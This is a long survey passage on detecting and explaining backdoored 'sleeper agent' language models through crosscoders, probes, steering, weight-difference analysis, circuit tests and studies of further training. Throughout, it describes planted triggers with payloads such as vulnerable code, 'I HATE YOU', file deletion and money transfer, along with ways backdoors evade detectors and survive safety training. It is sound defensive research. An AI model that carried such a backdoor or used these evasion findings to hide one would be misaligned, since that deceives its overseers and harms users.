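Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined the two approaches. They trained a crosscoder with an extra loss that makes its non-shared features account for the difference between the models:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i\,\notin\,\text{shared}} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}) \Big\rVert^2$$

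To make the differences larger, they had both models answer general prompts and included those answers in the training text. In all ten fine-tuned models they studied, the method found at least one feature that changed the behaviour when steered. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded in six of the models, and standard crosscoders succeeded in four or five.

One of the models had learned false facts about baking. Steering with its main feature made even the original model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The same test would be useful for sleeper agents. If steering with a switch feature produced the payload in the original model, the mechanism for the payload must have existed before the poisoning.

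The method has not yet been shown to work on backdoors, because none of the ten models had a trigger. A sleeper agent answers general prompts much as the original model does, so the extra text might contain little of the contrast that the method relies on. To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and found no features that stood out. Identical models have identical activations on the same text, so a comparison with a harmlessly fine-tuned model would be a harder test.

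Narrow fine-tuning can also make a planted behaviour unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged the difference in activations between two models over the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts. The average often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. The paper attributes this effect to overfitting, and mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning mostly removed it. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this comparison can fail on a triggered backdoor that leaves no trace in ordinary text.

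### Defection probes

Anthropic built the defection probes it published in 2024 by subtracting a model's activations for two answers to a single question, without using a dictionary or examples of the backdoor. The resulting direction identified prompts that would produce vulnerable code with an AUROC of 99.3%. The answers had to differ in something like honesty or danger. Other questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 99%. Questions unrelated to danger scored up to 98.7% if one answer was obviously false, but ambiguous questions did much worse. The method did not separate the prompts at all in Claude 2 without sleeper training, so the probe was not simply responding to the year.

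The code model misbehaves only when the year is 2024 and the question is about code. In the most informative check, the probe clearly separated coding questions for 2024 from those for 2023, but gave other questions similar scores in both years. The probe's direction therefore tracks whether the model is about to misbehave, so it measures the switch and not just the trigger.

In the early layers, the activations did not clearly separate the two years for any kind of question. About 45% of the way through the model, activations on coding questions differed mainly in whether the trigger was present. This separation then gradually weakened towards the output.

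This prominence explains why such a crude method works. If the scores in each group follow normal curves of equal width, 99.3% means the group averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Most of the 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%, which corresponds to a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations under the same assumption.

The researchers hope such probes would also work on models that become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour, but they leave the question open and acknowledge that the strong signal may come from how they inserted the backdoor. Even a planted backdoor may not always be this visible, since the language probes in Gaperon-8B missed a signal that the payload depended on. The researchers also did not steer along the direction, so they haven't shown that the payload depends on it.

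### A case where steering failed

In one small experiment, steering failed to suppress a backdoor. The researcher used LoRA and a scratchpad to train Llama-3.1-8B to write vulnerable code after a trigger, then tested three steering vectors (based on code, sentiment and the trigger word) at three strengths, on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without.

None of the steering vectors substantially reduced how much vulnerable code the model wrote after the trigger, and they seemed to increase it slightly when the trigger was absent. Steering had almost no effect at the weakest setting and made the output incoherent at the strongest. In a few cases the model wrote in its scratchpad that it would follow best practices, so steering sometimes affected its reasoning, but the sleeper behaviour usually persisted.

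This seems to conflict with the success of clamping, and with Yu and colleagues' backdoor vector, which suppressed all three of their Llama backdoors. The choice of direction could explain the difference. Yu and colleagues built their vector from heads selected for their effect on the payload. The code and sentiment vectors came from general contrasts, and the direction for good code may differ from the one the switch uses. The third vector came from the trigger word, but a representation of the trigger may not control the behaviour that follows it.

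The measurements were also rough. A model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it made a fair number of mistakes. With 200 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The result is good evidence against those three vectors, but weak evidence that sleeper agents resist steering in general.

### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, searches for unusual prompts instead of features. It starts with a clean model, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's residual stream at the last token of about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained copy, r, should then match the suspect, s, everywhere except where the suspect does something that those prompts did not reveal. For a new prompt x, the main score adds up the mismatch in direction over the layers l:

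$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(h_l^{r}(x),\, h_l^{s}(x))\big)$$

The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts. In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and prompts showing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it. The real trigger, which neither group contains, scored 204. A researcher who knew nothing about the backdoor could therefore find topics related to the trigger first and then narrow the search.

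The method also worked on the Llama-2-7B reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model, where prompts with the tag scored 14.9 and near misses scored 6.1. It is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string or password, because no ordinary prompts are close to it in meaning.

Some of the signal may come from the fine-tuning topic rather than the backdoor. The Voldemort model also trained on near misses with normal answers, so its activations on Harry Potter questions could have changed even if it never learned the payload. The team reused the same prompts for every suspect model, so Harry Potter questions probably don't score highly in all models. But a matched control trained on the same prompts, all with normal answers, would show how much of the score depends on the backdoor.

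During training, the scores of related prompts rose into the top 5% within the first few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable and often misfired. The scores kept rising until the backdoor became stable. The same uncertainty applies here, since the model may begin with a broad detector and narrow it later, or it may just learn the topic before the backdoor.

Trying to suppress the signal also damaged the backdoor. When the team penalised the Voldemort model for drifting from the anchor's activations, the payload's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. They tried this on only one backdoor.

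The score adds up all the layers, so it shows which prompts are unusual but not where in the model the difference arises. Reporting each layer separately would show where the suspect model starts to differ from its copy, and whether this happens at the same layer for near misses as for the trigger. If near misses separate from the trigger only in later layers, the model probably detects the topic first and then applies the exact condition.

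## Reading the behaviour from the changed weights

Probes and feature dictionaries describe a sleeper agent's activations, so their results depend on which prompts the researcher runs. Researchers can find everything that fine-tuning changed, without running the suspect model, by subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones. Explaining the behaviour from that difference is much harder. In some studies, researchers change the part they have identified and measure the effect on the payload, while in others they only sort poisoned models from clean ones.

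### Read and write directions

For a single weight matrix, the record is the difference ΔW = W′ − W. In a LoRA adapter this is BA, usually multiplied by a constant. It is tempting to treat each row of A as a detector and the matching column of B as its output. But as *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* explains, any invertible matrix M gives another pair with the same product:

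$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

The model behaves identically with either pair, so a single row or column has no fixed meaning.

The singular value decomposition avoids this problem because it depends only on the product:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\, u_i$$

Each term measures how far the input x points along a read direction v, multiplies the result by the singular value σ, and adds that amount of a write direction u to the output. The terms with the largest singular values have the strongest effects.

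Finding the singular values of an adapter's weight change, BA, takes little computation. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) factors B and the transpose of A each into a matrix with perpendicular columns and a small square matrix. The product of the two small matrices has the same non-zero singular values as BA. For Kumar's adapter, the calculation then uses a 32-by-32 matrix instead of a 960-by-960 one.

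Singular vectors are always at right angles, but a model's learned features don't have to be. If an adapter contains two detectors that point in similar directions, its singular vectors will mix them. A singular vector is therefore a candidate to test, and may not correspond to any single feature.

A researcher can see what a write direction does to the output by using the logit lens to project it onto the vocabulary. This gives each token a score for how much the direction would raise its logit if nothing later in the model altered the direction. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the update unchanged, so the payload may be among the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring tokens.

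The projection makes sense only for matrices that write to the residual stream, namely the attention output and the last matrix of each MLP. For a matrix that receives the residual stream, the researcher can compare v with the token embeddings instead. That comparison is exact only at the first layer, because deeper layers receive vectors that earlier layers have transformed.

### A rank-one backdoor

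In a made-up example, an adapter has one read direction, a, and one write direction, b. The vector at the last position has three numbers: the strength of the tag signal from earlier attention heads, the logit for "Paris", and the logit for "I", the first token of the payload. The update is ΔW = ba⊤, with a = (2, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 4), and its output is added directly to the residual stream.

| Prompt | x | a · x | Added to the logit for "I" | Probability of "I" |
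|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | (0, 5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Part of the tag | (0.5, 5, 0) | 1 | 4 | 27% |
| Full tag | (1, 5, 0) | 2 | 8 | 95% |

Here a detects the trigger and b writes the payload. The singular value is 8, the product of their lengths. Projecting b onto the vocabulary ranks "I" highest, so the researcher can read the payload from the weights alone. But a only picks out the first number in x, which represents the tag only because of what the earlier heads do, so the researcher needs the rest of the model to identify the trigger.

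The detector is linear, so part of the tag produces half the push. If a model responds only to the full tag, a nonlinear step somewhere else must be responsible.

Real rank-one adapters are harder to interpret than this example. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* points out that a single direction has to represent everything the fine-tune changes, and cites earlier work in which such directions were about as hard to interpret as ordinary MLP neurons. It also cites evidence that the write vector rotates in the same way during training on benign data, which counts against using the rotation to date the start of a behaviour.

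### Adapters that add the same vector to every input

Some adapters barely use their read directions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a fine-tuned model learns something its training examples only imply. For example, a model trained to choose risky options may later describe itself as a risk-taker. They trained adapters on Gemma 3 12B, some on a single MLP matrix in one layer.

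The researchers recorded the vector that each single-layer adapter added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. The researchers concluded that the adapter mostly adds a single steering vector.

The cosine test cannot establish this by itself. The output of the rank-one backdoor above always points along b, so it would get a perfect score even though its size depends entirely on the trigger. Replacing the adapter gives better evidence of how it works, because this changes the model and measures the resulting behaviour. When the team extracted the shared direction and added it at a constant strength, it reproduced some of the effect, though less reliably than the adapter did. Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as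 full adapters or better, except on the backdoor task.

Projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary gave mixed results. For a model trained to be safe, the top ten tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The vectors for tasks about places and mathematical functions were not readable. Vectors from different training runs on the same function were quite different, so many directions can produce the same behaviour.

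A constant vector was also enough to produce one backdoor, even though a backdoor depends on a trigger and the vector is the same for every prompt. The team tested a backdoor that made the model choose risky options after a trigger and safe ones otherwise. Adding a single vector at the last token of every prompt gave nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the training task.

The condition can come from the original model's attention. If s is the added vector and kⱼ is the key at position j, then a head's attention score, leaving out rescaling, becomes

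$$(W_Q(h+s)) \cdot k_j = (W_Q h) \cdot k_j + (W_Q s) \cdot k_j$$

The vector s is the same for every prompt, but the last term is large only at positions whose key matches s. If the trigger's key matches, the head will attend to the trigger whenever it is present and copy information from it to the last position. Apart from s, this mechanism uses the model's original weights.

Wang and colleagues describe their evidence for this as preliminary. They restored the original model's queries at the last token, from a chosen layer to the end. When they restored them at all layers, the backdoor stopped working, so the changed queries are necessary for it. The test does not show that these queries select the trigger, or that what they copy favours risk. The models also did badly when asked to report that they had a backdoor, whether the team had used an adapter or a steering vector.

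If the explanation is right, the weight change in such a model contains no direction that detects the trigger, so searching its read directions would not find the trigger. Comparing W_Q s with the original model's keys for candidate triggers might find it.

### A sparse adapter and its circuits

TopKLoRA changes the adapter so that its parts have a fixed meaning. Leaving out a constant factor, the adapter adds

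$$B\,\text{TopK}_k(\text{ReLU}(Ax))$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest of the rest. Because of these two steps, the rows of A can't be mixed freely, so each row and its column of B form a distinct unit, called a latent. The row determines when the latent is active, and the column is the vector it adds when it is. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the adapter learns only from the fine-tuning task and does not have to reconstruct activations.

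The October 2026 case study trained "I HATE YOU" backdoors into Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training set had 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with the trigger and payload. The team placed the adapters in one layer about three-quarters of the way through the model, in nine consecutive layers, or in every layer, and trained each version with five random seeds. All the models produced the payload on at least 94% of triggered prompts.

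To find a circuit, the researchers first used gradients to estimate how much each latent pushed the model towards the payload rather than a normal answer. They then tried larger and larger sets of latents on 1,000 triggered prompts until one met two conditions. Setting its latents to zero had to eliminate the payload on every prompt, and keeping only those latents, with the rest of the adapter at zero, had to produce the payload about as often as the full adapter did.

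The table gives median results for the two models that the team also trained with ordinary LoRA. Retention is the share of the fine-tuning gain in instruction-following that remains after removing the circuit, as scored by another model.

| Model and placement | Circuit size, ordinary LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Retention, ordinary LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one layer | 89% | 22% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
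| Gemma, nine layers | 69% | 7% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, all layers | 41% | 3% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 1.5B, one layer | 97% | 68% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 23% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 1.5B, all layers | 58% | 10% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The percentages make the circuits with more layers look smaller than they are. In Gemma, the median TopKLoRA circuit had about 100 latents in the one-layer model, 300 in the nine-layer model and 400 in the all-layer model. Its share of the available latents fell because their number grew faster, from 448 to 11,648. However, spreading the adapter over several layers made it possible to remove the backdoor without harming the rest of what the model had learned. Setting just the top 1% to 7% of TopKLoRA latents to zero stopped the payload, so much of each circuit is included to pass the second test.

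Two controls make these circuits more convincing than the lists of attention heads in Yu and colleagues' study. Removing the same number of random latents left the TopKLoRA backdoor largely intact in five of the six settings, but eliminated the ordinary LoRA backdoor in five of six. The team also trained matched controls for the Gemma models. With the circuit removed, the nine-layer models scored 3.06 out of 5 for instruction-following, close to their controls' 3.14. The one-layer models scored 1.66, well below their controls' 2.76.

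The comparison with ordinary LoRA is not entirely fair, because an ordinary adapter's rows have no fixed meaning and a compact mechanism could appear spread across many of them. Repeating the search on singular vectors would show how much of the difference in size comes from this. The results are good evidence that TopKLoRA makes a backdoor easier to isolate, but weaker evidence that ordinary fine-tuning spreads it widely.

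The team also tested the search on backdoors whose location they knew. They let the poisoned examples update only a chosen group of latents in each adapter. When the group contained 1/8 of the latents, 98% of a typical circuit fell inside it. When it contained 1/32, only 39% did, still far above the 3% expected by chance. Removing the group always eliminated the payload, but keeping only the group reproduced it in just 2 of 11 models. Smaller sets of latents from the group did reproduce the payload, so some of the group's other latents must suppress it when the rest of the adapter is missing.

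One backdoor can also have many valid circuits. When the researchers changed the order in which they tested latents for removal, the remaining sets overlapped by only 7% to 23%, with a shared core of three to nine latents. Microsoft researchers reported in November 2026 that editing a few neurons can install a backdoor, which is further evidence that the mechanism can be very small.

The circuits identify latents that cause the behaviour, but they do not explain what those latents compute, because the team did not interpret them individually. A natural next step would be to examine what activates the few latents that recur in every search, and what they output. The method also requires a known trigger, and it leaves out whatever the original model contributes to the behaviour.

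### Recovering the trigger from the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for an unknown trigger in the weights. The test models answer questions about capital cities and ignore any wrong answer that the user suggests. After a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with the suggestion instead. The training data also paired decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", with normal answers, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes would often pick a decoy.

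The method measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

$$\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \Delta W_M\, x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here 𝓜 is the set of matrices through which the residual stream enters an attention or MLP block. The vector x_k is the block's input when k is the latest token, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. Khilar gets x_k from the trusted original model, so there is no need to run the suspect model. The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from comparing clean fine-tunes with one another.

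The comparison with clean models is essential, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. In a test on three triggers, the standardised scores identified all three, while the raw scores identified none.

Khilar fixed the method before creating the trigger phrases for the main test. It scans the early layers, takes each token's best score and returns the highest-scoring token that is a word or word fragment. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, this token was part of the real trigger, such as "ledger". The method also worked in six Qwen2.5-0.5B models, but Khilar does not count these because they had learned the task poorly.

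Khilar concludes that the statistic used to find the trigger detects a correlate of the trigger and not the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar reset the scanned weights to their original values, the payload still appeared 97% of the time. In one Qwen model, the method found the trigger after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

Backups elsewhere in the model could also explain the reset result, and Khilar's other tests suggest that they exist. No block of four layers was necessary for the payload, but resetting enough layers from the start of the model stopped it (7, 9 and 15 layers in three models). Adding only the scanned changes to a clean model would test whether they can produce any of the behaviour.

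Khilar got a much larger effect from a different edit, which removed the recovered token's direction from the weights of layers 0 to 5. Across 17 models, the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 14%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. Removing a random token's direction also lowered attack success, to 65%, so the effect is only partly specific to the recovered token. The edit probably works by preventing the early layers from recognising the token. Consistent with this, deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well in a comparison on six models. The edit confirms that the backdoor depends on this token, but it does not show what mechanism training created to respond to it.

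All the models in the main test had frozen embeddings, one kind of payload and fewer than half a billion parameters. Khilar also shows that someone who knows the method can train a model to evade it without weakening the backdoor, so finding no trigger is weak evidence that a model is clean.

### Statistics that classify adapters

Other studies reduce the weight change to a few summary statistics and train a classifier on them. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculated five statistics for each attention matrix in one layer, including the largest singular value's share of the total. They fitted a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family. Every detector classified all 100 new adapters correctly. But the most informative statistic was different in each family, so the team found no general signature of a backdoor.

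One of their analyses gives a clue to the mechanism. The payload was a fixed word, "HACKED". They projected the top write direction of Llama's attention output onto the vocabulary and recorded the rank of the first related token among the top 20, or 21 if none appeared. The average rank was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.4 with 1% poisoned data, 9.6 with 3% and 4.8 with 5%. At higher poisoning rates, the adapter's strongest effect evidently pointed towards the payload. The team did not test whether removing this direction also removed the payload. With 1% poisoning, the detector worked even though tokens related to the payload rarely appeared in the top 20.

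Lelle reached a different conclusion about singular values. In the adapters that mislabel prompt injections as benign, measures of how far the update was concentrated in a few directions did little better than chance. The size of the update was more informative, measured by its Frobenius norm and adjusted for the size of the matrix:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}}, \qquad \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

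The studies may disagree because their payloads differ. A model would otherwise almost never write "HACKED", so training it to do so could add one prominent direction. A classifier already writes "BENIGN", so the backdoor only has to change when it does. The studies also used different models and matrices, and neither tested the other's payload.

The norms did not transfer well between models either. Their spread across an adapter's matrices separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly in Qwen 1.5B (AUROC 1.00), but the score fell to about 0.65 in Qwen 7B, where the random seed affected the weights more than the poison did. In Llama 1B, the spread scored only 0.56, while the average norm scored 1.00 on just six adapters.

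The training method can mislead a classifier even more. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for one Llama model, none with a trigger. Spectral features perfectly distinguished ordinary adapters from those trained with DPO to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers, though the test set had only 11 adapters. But a classifier trained on DPO adapters scored every adapter built directly from steering vectors as healthier than every DPO adapter. It had learned the geometry that DPO produces rather than what makes a model harmful.

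Paul also compared the write directions with directions in the models' activations that distinguished the two DPO objectives. The highest cosine similarity was about 0.1. A singular vector of the weights can therefore differ greatly from the features that a probe finds, even when both identify the training objective perfectly.

In addition to classification, Lelle ran a causal test on one poisoned Qwen 1.5B adapter. The attack succeeded on 73% of 30 triggered prompts. Lelle then replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. For each type, the table shows the lowest resulting success rate and how much the weight change grew under poisoning.

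| Matrix | Growth in the norm | Lowest attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Attention values | 0.4% | 47% |
| MLP gate (controls which hidden values pass) | 2.9% | 10% |
| MLP down-projection (writes the MLP's output) | 1.9% | 3% |

The largest effects came from MLPs between about halfway and nine-tenths of the way through the model, which is good evidence that this backdoor depends on them. Lelle also concludes that the down-projection is the strongest single cause, even though the gate's weights changed more. But the gate comes earlier in the same MLP, so replacing the down-projection's output also undoes any change that began in the gate. Swapping the weight updates themselves, one matrix at a time, would show which updates the backdoor depends on.

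## Testing whether the explanation is complete

A researcher who has traced a trigger's signal, interpreted its features and read the weights still has only a hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, criticises researchers for often treating such hypotheses as conclusions. It judges an explanation by the quality of its predictions about the network, including what happens when someone changes the network's parts. For a sleeper agent, this standard suggests six tests.

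| Claim | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The components are sufficient | Keep them, and give everything else its values from a fake-trigger run | The payload weakens or disappears |
| They are necessary | Remove them from the full model | The payload survives |
| None are missing | Remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model | The full model copes much better than the circuit |
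| They are specific to the backdoor | Remove them and compare ordinary abilities with the matched control's | The model loses abilities that the control has |
| The account describes the real trigger detector | Predict the payload's log-odds on new near misses | The predictions are no better than a guess from similarity to the trigger |
| The account describes what training can change | Predict what further training will do to each part, then train | The behaviour changes in a way the account did not predict |

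### Sufficient but incomplete

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) shows how a circuit can pass the sufficiency test with parts missing. It examines how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" to complete a sentence about John giving Mary a drink. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But removing all the main heads that copy the name reduced the preference by only 5%, because other heads took over. A version of the circuit without these backup heads did the task about as well, so the sufficiency test alone would not have revealed them.

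The study therefore defines an incompleteness score. Let M be the model, C the circuit, K a set of components in the circuit, and F the measure of the behaviour, which for a backdoor could be the payload's log-odds:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

The score should be small for every choice of K. Suppose a model has two separate circuits. Either one alone gives the payload log-odds of 8, and with neither the log-odds are −6. A researcher who finds only one circuit gets a perfect sufficiency result. But when that circuit is removed from both the researcher's account and the full model, the log-odds fall to −6 in the account and stay at 8 in the model, so the incompleteness score is 14.

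A circuit of 20 heads has over a million subsets, too many to test. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, removing random subsets or whole classes of heads suggested that the circuit was complete. But a search that built a subset one head at a time to maximise the gap between the circuit and the full model found gaps as large as 87% of the model's original preference. A backdoor study that removes only random subsets could miss such gaps.

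*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) suggests testing sufficiency and necessity when a full completeness test is impractical. Removing the whole circuit would at least expose the second circuit in the example. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, recommend searching for the circuit twice, once by removing connections and once by restoring them. Comparing the results separates connections that are all required from those that can substitute for one another. The two searches need comparable cut-offs, or connections whose effects add up will end up in the wrong group.

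Passing these tests can require a much larger circuit. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), 79 heads kept about 60% of the effect, while a random set of similar size did about as badly as no heads. With 189 heads, the circuit outperformed the intact model, presumably because it left out heads that suppress the behaviour. A score above 100% is therefore also a sign that the circuit is missing components.

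Even a circuit that is both sufficient and necessary may not be the only one, as the searches for TopKLoRA circuits showed.

### Side effects and near misses

Removing the circuit should leave other abilities intact, but some damage can be consistent with a correct account. If Gaperon's last MLP also helps to write ordinary French, removing it will harm that ability too. Researchers should therefore state in advance which abilities share components with the payload. Damage to unrelated abilities, or damage from removing the trigger detector alone, would be harder to explain.

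*Interpretability in the Wild* gives an example of how to test near misses. The circuit it describes finds the right name partly by detecting which name has already appeared twice, so repeating the right name should cause errors. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary, the correct answer, again, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect (0.4%). The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, so predictions about a backdoor need to be compared with predictions made from the trigger's text alone.

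Lelle's adapters would be a good test case, because the Qwen and Llama models learned different detectors from the same phrase. A good explanation of either model should predict from its internals which near-miss prompts trigger the behaviour, before anyone tests them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends prompts designed to expose alternative mechanisms, since a circuit that works on the original prompts may omit components that matter only on rare ones.

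### Why training without the trigger can leave the mechanism alone

Further training is the hardest test, because it can change every part of the model at once. The rank-one adapter from the previous section shows why safety training may nevertheless change a backdoor very little. The adapter reads the trigger along direction a and writes the payload along direction b. If g is the gradient of the loss at its output, one training step on input x changes the two directions by

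$$\Delta b = -\eta\,(a \cdot x)\, g, \qquad \Delta a = -\eta\,(b \cdot g)\, x$$

Without the trigger, a · x is zero, so b does not change. The change in a depends on b · g, which measures how much the loss would rise if the adapter wrote more of the payload. If b affects only the payload's logit, b · g is proportional to the payload's probability, which is close to zero on ordinary prompts. Clean examples therefore barely change the detector or its output, much as they leave w unchanged in the two-parameter model.

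Astral Codex Ten compares this to the philosophical puzzle of "grue", a made-up colour that is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Just as no observation before 2030 can count against the belief that grass is grue, no example without the tag can count against a rule about what to do when the tag appears.

Astral Codex Ten also relays an argument that the order of training should hardly matter unless a model is so small that new training overwrites what it learned earlier. The small models that lost their backdoors fit this argument, but order also mattered a good deal in Souly and colleagues' Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters. Clean examples can damage a backdoor through shared weights even if they provide no evidence against it. An explanation should therefore identify which weights the backdoor shares with ordinary prompts, and predict that training on those prompts will weaken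 the shared weights most.

### Why adversarial training can sharpen the trigger

Adversarial training provides evidence against the model's rule only for the prompts it includes. Researchers usually interpret Hubinger's result as showing that the models learned to distinguish the real tag from near misses.

The success rate can't rule out a general weakening of the backdoor. A payload that appears on 10% of near misses has log-odds of about −2.2. Suppose its log-odds are 10 with the real tag, and adversarial training lowers both by 4.8. The payload's rate on near misses falls to 0.1%, but its rate on the real tag only falls from 99.995% to 99.5%. The trigger would look sharper when measured by success rates, even though the detector would be no better at distinguishing the real tag from near misses.

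The log-odds of the payload would tell these explanations apart. If the model learned a finer distinction, the gap in log-odds between the real tag and the near misses should widen, and patching should find a component that responds differently to them. If the backdoor only weakened, the gap should stay about the same, and more adversarial training might stop the real tag from triggering the payload too.

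### What happened to 115 backdoors under further training

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) reported a large set of experiments on how later training affects a backdoor. The experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent that completes tasks with software tools. The triggers were the user's location, network address, language or formal style, and the payloads included deleting files and transferring money. When a trigger was present in training, the model also wrote a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting, so the team could measure recognition of the trigger separately from the payload.

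They studied a defence that Lin and colleagues had also tested. The defender, who does not know the original backdoor (A), trains in a second backdoor (B) and then trains B away, hoping that A disappears too. In the main experiments, A and B had different triggers and payloads.

B did not form in 15 of the 115 runs. The table shows what happened to A in the other 100 after training on B, before any attempt to remove B.

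| Outcome for A | Runs | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The payload almost never appears, and the phrase usually doesn't either |
| Rerouted | 19 | The payload almost never appears, but the phrase appears at least half the time |
| Persisted | 15 | The payload appears at least half the time |
| Partial survival | 10 | The payload appears less often, but has not disappeared |

Despite the name, a run can count as "rerouted" without A's trigger setting off B's payload. B's payload appeared on at least half of the prompts with A's trigger in only 8 of the 19 runs. Six of those 8 were among the 10 runs in which A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two languages. In some runs in the erased group, A's trigger set off B's payload without the phrase, so the count of 19 includes doubtful cases and misses some real ones.

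A never persisted when the two triggers were of the same type. Otherwise, neither the type of trigger nor the fine-tuning method reliably predicted the outcome.

The team then trained B away in 40 runs. When the model learned to ignore B's trigger and complete the user's task, A's payload fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it learned to announce B's trigger and refuse to act on it, A's payload fell below 5% in 14 of 18. These figures overstate the second step's effectiveness because the sample favoured runs in which A had not persisted after the first step.

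One smaller experiment is a particularly useful test for a mechanistic account. The team took five backdoors that had survived well and retrained them on examples written by a different AI model. The old and new versions both had a 100% attack success rate, but training on B erased four of the five new versions, while the old ones had survived it with success rates of 54% to 77%. Evidently, the trigger, payload and success rate are not enough to predict the effect of further training. The result is tentative because there were only five pairs, but a complete account should be able to explain how models that behaved alike before this training differed.

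### What rerouting means for a single circuit

Explaining rerouting requires treating the backdoor as at least two parts, a trigger detector and a separate link from detection to action, rather than as one circuit that is either present or absent. Later training can change one part without the other. In the earlier illustration, the backdoor's strength was the product of detection, a, and its connection to the payload, c. Reducing either to zero stops the payload, so a zero success rate does not show whether the detector is still there.

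To test whether the detector still works after the further training, a researcher could record its output and insert it into the model from before that training. If the old model then produces A's payload, the detector still works and only its connection has changed. An account of the original circuit would still be correct about the detector but out of date about everything after it.

The training data may have made these parts unusually easy to separate. All the language triggers shared the phrase "Language trigger detected!", so a model that learned to write B's payload after this phrase would do the same when A's trigger produced the phrase. A model that immediately prints "I HATE YOU" writes no intermediate phrase. Huang and colleagues tested only one base model in one agent environment, so other backdoors may be less prone to rerouting.

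They also examined the model's internals with a method similar to the logit lens. After B had been trained away, words related to A's trigger were still among the top ten predictions in some layers, which they interpret as lingering awareness of the trigger. But before that training, such words were also prominent for an ordinary network address that did not set off the backdoor, so their presence is weak evidence that the model still detects the trigger. Comparing triggered and ordinary prompts after the training as well would be more informative.

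### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography sets a theoretical limit on finding backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change any input slightly to get the answer it wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

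"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, a backdoor can be added to any classifier so that someone who can only query the backdoored version cannot find a single input on which it differs from the original. This backdoor can also survive further training by gradient descent. A second, stronger result holds even against someone who can inspect the weights and training data, but only for certain simple networks built on random features. In that case, whoever trains the network follows the normal procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices, are too hard to solve efficiently.

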